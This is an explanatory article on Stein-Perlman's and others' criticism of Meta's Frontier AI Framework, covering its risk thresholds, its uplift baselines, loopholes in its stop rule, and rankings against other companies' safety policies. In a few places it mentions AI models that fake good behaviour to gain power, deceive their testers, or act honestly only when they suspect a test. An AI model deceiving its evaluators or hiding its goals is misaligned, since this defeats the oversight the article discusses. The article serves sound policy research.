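# Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism of Meta's Frontier AI Framework

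## What Meta's framework says and why Meta designed it that way

The Frontier AI Framework is a policy on catastrophic risks from advanced AI that Meta, the developer of the Llama models, published on 3 February 2025. It sets out when Meta would keep a dangerous model from the public and when it would stop developing one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website on the safety practices of AI companies, criticised it the same day in *Meta: Frontier AI Framework* (2025). He said that the thresholds for cyberattacks seemed very high, that the rule for stopping development seemed easy to avoid triggering, and that Meta gave no details on risk assessment. He later called the framework "~meaningless".

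Stein-Perlman had launched the website, AI Lab Watch, in April 2024. It was a one-person project with no funding or affiliation, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scored companies, eventually seven of them, on what they had publicly done. His criteria included whether a company tested its models for dangerous capabilities, how well it could protect them from theft, and whether it was preparing for models that fake good behaviour to gain power. He described the scores as largely judgment calls, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

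### What companies promised in Seoul

Meta wrote its framework to fulfil a voluntary commitment. On 21 May 2024, Meta and fifteen other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its framework about a week before that deadline. Such a document is commonly called a frontier safety policy, but Stein-Perlman often calls it an "RSP", after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

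The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A mitigation is anything that lowers a model's risk, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering misuse or restricting who can use it. The signatories also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models came to the thresholds. They could define the thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how they deploy the model, as long as someone could tell whether a model had crossed them. They would develop and deploy a model further only if the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep the risk below it, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

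Each company had to decide for itself what level of risk was acceptable. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that no consensus exists on this.

### From catastrophes back to capabilities

Meta (2025) works backwards from harm. The policy applies to future Meta models that "match or exceed" the best in existence (the glossary has only "exceed"). Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes, which are large-scale harms that access to such a model could directly cause. For each outcome, it describes one or two threat scenarios, which are ways a particular kind of attacker could reach that outcome. For each scenario, it gives examples of enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need for the attacker to succeed.

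An outcome must meet four conditions to get onto the list. Meta must be able to trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. The harm must be devastating and large-scale. Its effects must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. And the outcome must be "net new", meaning that it cannot currently be brought about as described (at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost) with existing tools and resources. For example, criminals already break into companies and hold their data to ransom, so Meta lists a fully automated version of the crime that succeeds against a well-defended company, quickly or for much less than such a service costs on the black market.

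That is the first of three cybersecurity outcomes, in which a model compromises, from start to finish, a corporate network with up-to-date software and strong login protection. The example of an enabling capability is reliable, professional-level success at complex "capture the flag" challenges, in which hackers break into practice systems. In the second outcome, the model finds and exploits zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use before defenders have found and fixed them. These flaws would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, and the model's cost is again far below the black-market price. The third outcome is widespread economic damage through long-running scams in which the model handles everything from winning the victim's trust to moving the money.

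The three outcomes in chemical and biological weapons differ mainly in who the attacker is and what the weapon can do:

- Small groups with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. They either learn to manage complex chemical and biological work or become able to carry out difficult laboratory protocols consistently.
- Well-resourced, highly skilled groups obtain biological weapons as powerful as known high-impact agents, by producing such an agent at scale or by improving a weaker one.
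- A group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a biological agent with significant new capabilities.

The enabling capabilities in this domain include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to reproduce complete laboratory protocols and use biological design software. Meta does not publish the full steps of its eight scenarios or the complete lists of capabilities, and says it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. It left room to add outcomes in entirely new domains, and the policy's 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also covers loss of control over AI.

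Meta's reasoning depends on each threat scenario describing one essential part of the route to a catastrophe. Suppose a weapon requires several steps and an attacker cannot complete one of them. If the model does not get the attacker past that step, the attacker cannot cause the catastrophe, however much the model helps elsewhere. If it does, another step may still stop the attacker. Meta therefore treats failure on the test as enough to conclude that the model would not enable the catastrophe, and success as a reason to investigate further.

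### How Meta tests a model and assigns a risk level

Before training, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to track the new model against. If it expects the new model to go well beyond the current frontier, it looks for novel threats in advance. Meta starts testing on an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. It runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. If the model performs too poorly on the enabling capabilities for any scenario to work, Meta continues training and monitors those capabilities. If the model performs well enough, Meta tests whether an attacker could use it to carry out the scenario. Meta typically repeats its evaluations near the end of training.

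A weak test result means little unless the testers tried hard to draw out what the model can do, an effort researchers call elicitation. Meta commits to testing a version of the model that accounts for the tools and supporting software a particular attacker might add, and to allowing for deception by the model. Meta may also consider obstacles the attacker faces, such as the price of computing power or the lack of a laboratory.

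Meta then has to judge the model's uplift and whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Uplift is how much the model helps someone carry out the scenario, compared with what they could do without it. Meta may measure it by giving one group of people the model and a control group only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Uniquely enabling a scenario is a stronger condition, which means that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

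| Risk level | Which models belong there | Access and security | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Meta may release it, with mitigations that suit the test results and the plan |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a threat scenario | Only a core research team has access, with protections against hacking and theft | Meta does not release it, and works to bring the risk down to moderate |
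| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Only a small number of experts have access, with protections as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Meta stops development |

The deployment context is how Meta plans to make the model available. Meta might keep the model inside the company and its products, share it with a few trusted partners, or release it in full. For Meta, full release has usually meant open weights, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run them and modify them. The critical level depends on the proposed context, so the same model could be at different levels under different release plans. The mitigations Meta lists include further training, misuse filters, blocking users in certain regions, and releasing a model in stages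 so others have time to prepare.

When a model reaches the critical level, Meta first pauses development, tries to reduce the risk to moderate, and looks for remaining barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. For example, a model might let unskilled people carry out a dangerous laboratory protocol, but they might still be unable to obtain a restricted ingredient. Meta would then add that step to the policy as a new threat scenario and test the model again. If the model cannot help them obtain the ingredient, it can be reclassified as high risk, which still rules out external release. If Meta finds no remaining barrier, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has adequate ones.

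Under Meta's framework, research and product teams review the risk that remains after mitigation, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. "A leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more mitigations. "Senior-level decision-makers" give final approval to the assessment of uplift, after input from experts, including outsiders "where appropriate". Meta gives no names or job titles for either group. It also does not commit to a fixed set of tests or to numerical cut-offs, because it considers the science of evaluation not yet robust enough to supply them. The experts deliberate over the evidence instead.

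### Meta's reasons

Much of what makes an AI model dangerous also makes it useful. A model with doctoral-level knowledge of biology could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help many more people do medical research. Restricting every model with such knowledge would give up that research and may not stop the weapon, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Meta therefore wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a capability on its own, and asks whether anyone could use the model to cause the harm. Meta also argues that thresholds based on catastrophes should last longer, because capabilities change as the technology develops while the catastrophes worth preventing stay much the same. Finally, a short list of outcomes lets the company concentrate on the most urgent dangers rather than theoretical ones.

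The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, compares this design with three alternatives in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones. A threshold based on an acceptable probability and size of harm, like the one aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures per flight hour, comes closest to what society cares about, but AI developers lack the historical data to make reliable estimates. Most companies use capability thresholds, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. These are easier to test for, but may not reflect how people would use the system in practice. The Forum says outcome-based thresholds like Meta's could be a "promising compromise" and a link between measuring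 capabilities and estimating risk. Its only example is Meta's own announcement, so it does not yet have a record of use to support this endorsement, only the logic of the design.

Meta's decision to count only the risk that a model adds follows from the same interest in actual harm. Holding a model back reduces the chance of catastrophe only by the amount the model would have added. If an attacker can get equally good help from a textbook or a rival's model, the public loses the new model's benefits for almost no gain in safety. Competition strengthens the argument. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes the alternative as a static baseline, which fixes the standard of risk at a particular date. The Forum notes that such a baseline gives consistency but could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker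 safeguards. It sees drawbacks in both approaches and leaves the choice between them open.

The benefits of open release matter more to Meta's case than they would to the case of a company that only sells access to its models. Meta argues in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) that free access to powerful models lets people who could not otherwise afford the technology compete and innovate, and that open models are essential to American leadership in innovation, economic growth and national security. It also presents openness as a safety measure, because outside researchers can examine open models and Meta can use their findings to improve its risk assessments.

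For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to develop and release them. It concedes that this is imprecise, because benefits and risks appear gradually and on different timescales, the value of a scientific discovery is hard to quantify, and people will disagree about how much even a measurable productivity gain matters to society. Meta still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it pushes the company towards mitigations that address a significant risk without eliminating the model's benefits.

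## Stein-Perlman's case against the thresholds and the stop rule

Stein-Perlman's short post of 3 February 2025 consists mostly of extracts from Meta's policy with brief judgments between them, and he leaves several of his reasons unstated. He read the policy as promising that if Meta built a model with dangerous capabilities, it would not release the weights. Meta might still offer the model through an API, which lets customers use a model running on the company's servers, but the model would then have "decent robustness to jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. This was a real restriction for a company that usually published its weights. He objected to how Meta would decide that a model was dangerous and to what, if anything, would make it stop.

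### Tests, cyberattacks and mitigations

Stein-Perlman wrote "No details on risk assessment" and referred readers to his own comparison of companies' testing practices. This is slightly too strong. Meta names one test, a set of cybersecurity evaluations called CyberSecEval that it developed and published, and describes the kinds of testing it may use. But an outsider could not work out a model's risk level from its test scores, because Meta considered it too early to set numerical cut-offs. Fourteen months later Meta published some, so either the science had advanced or Meta could have set provisional cut-offs from the start. For the two hacking outcomes, a model now counts as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple practice challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each.

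On cyberattacks, Stein-Perlman said only that the threshold "seems very high to me". The wording of the outcomes supports him. The first requires a fully automated attack, so it would exclude a model that let an experienced criminal attack ten times as many companies if the criminal still had to make the key decisions. It would also exclude a model that could break into badly defended hospitals but nothing harder. Meta's "net new" condition explains why it set the bar there, but a steep rise in a familiar crime can do as much damage as a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety policies, harshly criticized most of Meta's document but thought the cybersecurity list looked like a good-faith effort, though he noted that he was no expert in the field. The 2026 version lowers the bar by referring to targets whose security is typical of their kind, but it also requires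 large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Stein-Perlman also called the commitment as a whole "very high-level". Neither the ban on releasing high-risk models nor the rule for stopping development has a standard an outsider could check. The ban, for example, depends on what Meta's senior staff consider significant uplift.

An early copy of the post said "No details on mitigations". The later text lists Meta's four examples and calls them "not promising, insofar as they're detailed". He does not say why, but the examples suggest a reason:

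- Fine-tuning, which is further training, can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away again.
- Misuse filters check what goes into and comes out of a model. Someone running their own copy can leave them out.
- Sanctions screening and regional blocking control who gets the model from Meta, but not who gets a copy from someone else.
- Staged release gives defenders time to prepare. Once the weights are public, though, nobody can recall them.

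These measures suit a model on Meta's own servers much better than one with open weights. This is consistent with Stein-Perlman's reading of what Meta had promised, and it means the main protection against a dangerous model is the decision not to publish it.

### How much harm counts as new

In a footnote, Stein-Perlman pointed out what he called "one of several loopholes". Meta's policy describes uplift relative to people who have existing AI models, so Meta could release a dangerous model if another company's model, as deployed, is similarly dangerous.

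Suppose a small group attempting a large-scale attack would succeed 10% of the time with non-AI tools, 30% with a rival's open model, and 32% with Meta's new model. Meta's model adds 22 percentage points compared with non-AI tools, but only 2 compared with the rival's model. Meta has no numerical cut-off, but 22 points would probably count as significant uplift and block the release, while 2 points could easily pass as moderate risk.

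There is a good case for the smaller number, because the rival's model is already public and Meta would prevent at most 2 points by holding its own back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk, rather than the total, for most dangers that AI worsens but does not create. It adds that the baseline needs a clear definition, because it could include or exclude current AI systems, even the company's own earlier models. It also warns that if the baseline counts models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

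Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, agree that measuring added risk is generally sensible, but they have doubts about using a competitor's model as the baseline. The calculation works only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose that in the example half of the attackers have never heard of the rival's model, but everyone hears about Meta's. Meta's release then raises the average success rate from 20% to 32%, an increase of 12 points, although a comparison between the two models shows a difference of only 2.

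Small increases can also add up. If four more developers each release a model that raises the success rate by 2 points over the last, each can truthfully report a tiny increase while the rate climbs from 32% to 40%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), shifting baselines could let the total risk rise undetected. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

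If a rival keeps its model behind strong filters, the model gives attackers much less help than it would with open weights, so by Stein-Perlman's account it would not justify an open release by Meta. Mowshowitz feared that Meta would cite a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify publishing a similar one, and the policy does not rule this out.

In Meta's defence, the phrase about existing AI models appears only in a glossary entry on uplift studies, which are one kind of test, and Meta never says it will measure uplift only this way. But it offers no other baseline, so Stein-Perlman's inference is reasonable. The 2026 version partly fixes this. An outcome now counts as "net new" if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a harm can count even if a rival's chatbot already makes it possible. However, the control group in an uplift study still has access to existing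 AI models.

### Two ways around the stop rule

Stein-Perlman's most important objection is that Meta's rule for stopping development "seems easy to never trigger". He thought the same of OpenAI's rule. Meta's rule depends on the "proposed deployment context", which Meta chooses, so it can avoid triggering the rule by proposing a narrower context.

Suppose the example has no rival model, and Meta's threat scenario is a small group with at least a 25% chance of carrying out the attack. The group has a 10% chance without AI and a 32% chance with unrestricted access to Meta's model, so the model makes the scenario possible. The figures below are also invented.

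| Proposed deployment context | The group's chance of success | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 32%, because the group can strip out the safeguards | The model is at critical risk, and Meta stops development |
| Filtered service | 12%, because filters block most of the help | Meta may offer the service if it considers 2 points insignificant |
| Internal use | 10%, because the group has no access | The stop rule does not apply, and Meta can keep developing the model |

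The weights are the same in every row. If the filters were weak and the group still succeeded 28% of the time, Meta could restrict the model to internal use. The stop rule would then apply only if the model were dangerous inside the company, for example because thieves could probably steal it.

Meta could also get around the rule by pointing to a mitigation so drastic that nobody would want the resulting product, such as making a service refuse every question about biology and chemistry. Meta's table reserves the critical level for risks that "cannot be mitigated", so on Stein-Perlman's reading, the existence of such a mitigation is enough to keep a risk below that level.

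Part of this objection has an answer, although Meta does not give it. If open weights are dangerous and a filtered service is not, a safety policy should lead Meta to choose the filtered service. Avoiding the stop rule also does not allow Meta to release a dangerous model, because it must first reduce the risk to moderate with actual rather than hypothetical mitigations. These points address the danger of giving the public access to the model, but not the danger of building it. Meta could keep making a model more capable after finding it too dangerous to release, and would then depend on its security and on nobody inside the company misusing the model.

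Meta's text also supports a stricter reading. The glossary's test for critical risk is that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model", with no mention of mitigation, and Meta says it "will pause development" once a model "appears to uniquely enable" a scenario. On this reading, Meta would have to pause before it could look for a narrower release plan. But Meta designs its evaluations around the planned release, so a model it intended from the start to keep inside the company might never appear to enable anything.

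The 2026 version addresses this by extending the critical level to models whose continued development could itself contribute substantially to a threat scenario, so a narrow release plan does not exempt a model. But the same revision weakened the consequence of reaching that level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", which allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

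### What "uniquely" means

The Center for AI Policy, which called for binding AI safety evaluations in the United States, commended Meta for publishing the policy but found the word "uniquely" unclear. Its *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) asks whether a model still uniquely enables a scenario if another model would enable it too, or if a few human experts could manage without AI. With the rival's model back in the example, the group already has a 30% chance, which is above the 25% line. Read literally, Meta's definition then implies that Meta's model uniquely enables nothing, however dangerous it is. Williams and colleagues likewise cannot tell how Meta would apply the test.

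Aidan O'Gara, commenting under Stein-Perlman's post, came to almost the opposite conclusion. He was "very happy" to see the policy and thought it a meaningfully stronger commitment than he had expected. But he asked whether the high and critical levels might be the same thing. He reasoned that the "net new" condition takes cost into account, and that any help makes an attack possible for someone with slightly less money or time. He noted that attackers have already made biological weapons, citing the anthrax attacks. So a model that made any part of the work cheaper would "uniquely enable" an attack on some smaller budget and count as critical, leaving almost nothing at the high level. He asked whether he had missed something.

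The argument works only if Meta can redraw a scenario for every possible budget. Meta fixes its scenarios in advance, and most of them contain some kind of cutoff. In the example, a model that raised the group's chances from 10% to 20% would give significant uplift without reaching 25%, so it would be high risk but not critical. But some of Meta's cutoffs are so vague that O'Gara is right about them. One scenario is that a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent. It is hard to see how a model could give significant uplift towards that without also enabling it. Mowshowitz noticed a similar conflict. He thought significant uplift was a reasonable standard for withholding a model, but could not reconcile it with the policy's emphasis on harms that would be impossible without the model.

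O'Gara's reading would put many models at the critical level, while Stein-Perlman worried that Meta would never have to stop. Their conclusions differ because "uniquely" can refer to two different comparisons, and Meta's definition does not settle which to use. Almost any improvement is unique compared with what an attacker could do before on exactly the same budget, but almost none is unique compared with everything else available, including rival models. Even on O'Gara's reading, Meta could still narrow the deployment context, so accepting his argument would lead to more critical findings without forcing Meta to stop more often.

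In 2026 Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as its main standard with "substantially contribute to", meaning the model is "a material factor" in the outcome. Two similar models can both be material factors, so a rival's release of one no longer automatically exempts Meta's. Deciding what counts as material still takes judgment.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have "all" of the enabling capabilities for a scenario before it can cross a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not cross it. This slightly misdescribes the policy, which uses the full set of capabilities to decide whether to investigate further. A model that lacks one could still be at high risk, because that level requires only significant help with key capabilities or tasks. Meta can also reply that it lists only essential capabilities, so a model without one of them cannot carry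 out the scenario alone. But a trained chemist might need help with only one step, and a less skilled attacker could use a second model to fill the gap. Meta may miss these cases if it looks closely only at models that have every capability. The 2026 version says that testers may explore what happens when someone divides a task among several models.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

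Mowshowitz complained that the policy had no section on governance "at all". Strictly speaking this is wrong, since its second section, "Governance & transparency", describes how Meta reviews a model before release. His more specific complaints are better supported. Meta did not give the criteria its leaders would use to decide on a release, and it set no procedure for making the policy more permissive. The missing procedure matters for the stop rule because Meta can move a model from critical to high by adding a threat scenario to the policy. Mowshowitz also objected to relying on barriers that exist today. An attacker who cannot get a restricted ingredient this year may find a substitute next year, and Meta cannot take back a model it has published.

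The 2026 version names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible. In it, Meta promises a process for employees to report breaches of the policy, and says it will publish a justification for each policy change in a change log. The log's entry for that version lists the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but gives no reason for it.

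## How Meta's policy compares with other companies' policies

Most of the faults Stein-Perlman found in Meta's policy also appear in its competitors' policies. Judged only as a document, the 2025 policy was about average. It described possible catastrophes in more detail than most and made a firmer promise to stop, but it covered fewer dangers and had weaker oversight. Meta ranks much lower when assessors also look at what companies do.

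### Stein-Perlman on the other policies

In his February 2025 post, Stein-Perlman considered OpenAI's commitments as general as Meta's and its stop rule just as easy to avoid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, later published a critique of five policies as the authors' own view. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) shows how OpenAI could avoid its rule. Under its December 2023 policy, OpenAI would stop developing a model whose risk stayed "critical" after mitigation. But it could continue "safety-enhancing" development, and even work on capabilities if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. OpenAI had described training on human feedback as its main way of aligning models with human values. Companies also use that training to make chatbots more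 useful, so if it counts as safety-enhancing, it is hard to see what the rule forbids.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a critical model "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI therefore can't avoid the requirement by proposing a narrower release, as Meta could under its 2025 policy.

Stein-Perlman retracted part of his criticism of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published a draft policy on 10 February 2025. A commenter objected to putting the new policies "in the same bucket", since Meta's was very different from Google DeepMind's or xAI's, and pointed out that xAI had set concrete thresholds that were not extremely high. Stein-Perlman replied that this was mostly right and apologised for his sloppiness. He still worried that a model trained to refuse could score low on a test of dangerous knowledge even though a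 determined user could extract that knowledge. He wanted skilled testers to attack the safeguards and either fail to break them or find it so difficult that the model no longer made it easier to cause harm.

This concession doesn't help Meta. The commenter defended xAI by pointing to its numbers, and Meta had none.

But a numerical threshold can be badly chosen. In its final policy of August 2025, xAI dropped the draft's capability thresholds. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Stein-Perlman called the policy "profoundly unserious". He argued that a model hiding its goals could behave honestly when it suspected a test, and that 50% would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing. The following week xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty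 rate of 71.9%. The company argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant, but its policy made no exception for that.

xAI's threshold was a poor measure of safety, but it did let outsiders see that the company had broken its own rule. Nobody could have caught Meta this way in 2025, because Meta's own staff decided what counted as significant uplift.

### What the policies contain

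METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for stopping. Meta's policy has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The other six each lack at least one. METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague rule counts as much as a strict one.

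Meta's clearest disadvantage is in the dangers its policy covers. Eight of the twelve companies include loss of control over AI, or AI that automates AI research and so speeds up progress beyond what people can oversee. Meta's 2025 policy treated neither as a danger in its own right. It mentioned automated research only as something testers should consider because it might make a model more capable. This is a serious gap by Stein-Perlman's standards, because he considers misuse a smaller danger than some others.

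His complaint about Meta's high threshold for cyberattacks applies to some competitors but not all:

- Microsoft's "high" level includes meaningful help to attackers of low to medium skill who want to carry out highly disruptive attacks, so a person can still do much of the work.
- Amazon's threshold is material help that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use.
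- OpenAI's "high" level is closer to Meta's outcomes. A model can reach it by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.
- Anthropic had no cyber threshold, only a commitment to keep investigating the risk.

Meta counts significant help towards a fully automated attack as enough to withhold a model, so its threshold is lower than its list of outcomes suggests. However, Microsoft and Amazon count even help with attacks that are far from fully automated. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's "critical" thresholds for hacking and AI research also sounded very high.

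Other companies also have versions of the loophole Stein-Perlman found in Meta's comparison with existing AI models. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar exception, with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote that it might follow its own policy only if others adopted similar measures. Meta's version is harder to notice because Meta can make the comparison with rivals when it measures uplift, before there is any decision to announce. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a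 baseline without generative AI, so a rival's new chatbot doesn't make their models look less dangerous.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a policy that did not mention it, to 100%, for one that met it to the highest standard. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

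Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%, with a policy SaferAI had helped to write). The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so immature science can't explain all of the low scores. Meta did best on modelling how harm could happen, because it published concrete threat scenarios. It scored only 15% on governance, with zero for internal audit, board oversight and encouraging employees to speak up.

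Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, a lead too small to mean much. Google DeepMind was seven points ahead on reducing risks and slightly behind on the other three groups. If reducing risks counted for 40% of the total and the other groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead 21.6% to 21%.

Stelling and colleagues also called Meta's commitment to halt development, and its process for deciding when to do so, "highly commendable". Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid triggering this commitment. Stelling and colleagues noted that the "uniquely enable" test limits it, but they scored whether a company describes a process, not whether the process would work. They warn that a company could score well on thresholds while setting them too high to catch dangerous capabilities in time. Stein-Perlman suspected Meta of this, so the high score does not answer his criticism. It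 does show that Meta's wording was firmer than some competitors'. Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may" include pausing, which Collman and colleagues called "alarmingly toothless".

The two assessments disagree more sharply about dangers that nobody has foreseen. Meta counts a catastrophic outcome only if it can identify a path that leads to it. Collman and colleagues object that failing to find a path does not show that none exists, and say Meta has "virtually guaranteed the inadequacy" of its own assessments. Stelling and colleagues, however, gave Meta the highest score for its plans to look for new risks after release and add them to its policy. Both judgments can be right, because Meta would search for new threats, but a threat it had not yet identified would not affect its decision to release a model.

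Google DeepMind's policy has a similar limit, because it starts from "foreseeable paths" to harm. According to Collman and colleagues, none of the five companies adequately accounts for the possibility that tests will miss a dangerous ability, and none has a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They want companies to publish even rough estimates, including an estimate for dangers the companies have not thought of. No company came close to this standard, so it is little help in judging whether Meta was worse than the rest. Their criticism of open weights is more specific to Meta, which they say largely fails to acknowledge how easily users can remove safety training once they have the weights.

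Meta's framework is also weak on protecting model weights from theft. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for saying how tightly it would restrict access at each risk level, but 10% for describing its security measures. Amazon described its measures in nearly three pages. Stein-Perlman compared the security plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Meta's. He found even those three very inadequate, because they planned for level 3 or 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 5, the highest, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

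### Scores that include conduct

Stein-Perlman's own scorecard gives a much worse picture of Meta. On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI 3%, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. These scores cover testing, research and security as well as written policy. Multiplying Meta's score in each category by the category's weight shows where its 5% came from:

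| Category | Weight | Meta's score | Points for Meta | Google DeepMind's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 0.3 | 29% |
| Preventing scheming (models that fake good behaviour to gain power) | 21% | 2% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 3.9 | 56% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 0 | 4% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% | 0 | 13% |
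| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0 | 26% |

Meta earned about 3.9 of its 4.6 points for safety research. Without that category it would have had 0.7 points, about the same as Microsoft and fewer than xAI's 2.9. Meta got no points for preventing misuse, although misuse was the main subject of its policy. That category covers only models that customers use through a company's servers, so Meta may have scored zero partly because it tends to publish its models' weights instead.

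Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and someone else could reasonably choose different weights. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each matched or beat Meta in every category, so no weighting would put Meta ahead of them. In July 2025 he said that he rarely criticised Meta or xAI because there was much less to write about, in xAI's case because the company did so little on safety.

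The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also rates companies' conduct. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, gave Meta a D and ranked it fifth of seven companies. The December edition gave Meta another D and ranked it sixth of eight. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Meta rose to fourth of nine with a D+. For that edition, seven experts graded companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

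Meta rose in the ranking mainly because two competitors' scores fell. Its own score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. Google DeepMind, in third place, had 2.01.

Meta's best grade in 2026 was a C- for its safety framework, and its worst was an F for its approach to existential risk. The institute credited Meta with publishing more detail about how it identifies threats, but still recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit the policy. Anthropic's framework got a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. Meta was therefore closer to the leaders on its written policy than on its overall score, as the difference between SaferAI's study and Stein-Perlman's scorecard would suggest.

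### Are safety policies the right thing to judge?

These rankings depend on the assumption that a company's policies, tests and research are a good guide to how responsible it is. A commenter disputed this in July 2025, after Stein-Perlman criticised xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without testing it for dangerous capabilities. The commenter thought the key question was what regulation xAI was asking for. They called other companies' safety policies "pretty fake seeming" and said the policies appeared powerless. They also argued that anyone working out from first principles what a responsible company should do would look at other things.

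The argument starts from the claim that current models are safe and models far more capable than humans will be unsafe, whichever company makes them. No developer is close to aligning such a system, and safeguards against misuse don't address this larger danger. If that is true, the differences between Meta's policy and Anthropic's hardly matter. A company can still influence whether anyone builds such systems soon by calling for regulation, speaking openly about catastrophic risk, or using AI to help people coordinate.

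The commenter also thought that companies had written many of these policies to confuse people about the risks. Such policies do harm by reassuring the public, so a company that publishes nothing might be doing better. The commenter still thought companies should keep their promises, and agreed that xAI had done badly by missing its own deadline for updating its policy.

Stein-Perlman shared the pessimism about safety policies and tests, but not the conclusion. He thought a company affects the chance of catastrophe mostly through how well it prepares for dangerous models, and he doubted that a single company could change regulation enough for that to matter most. He argued that even a weak policy gives evidence about that preparation. For example, it can show whether a company plans only to lower its model's score on a biology test or also to check whether its safeguards withstand attack.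 It can also show whether the company ignores the possibility that a model works against its developers or names techniques for dealing with it. He also considered it a bad sign if a company relied on poor tests to call a model safe, or gave no reason at all.

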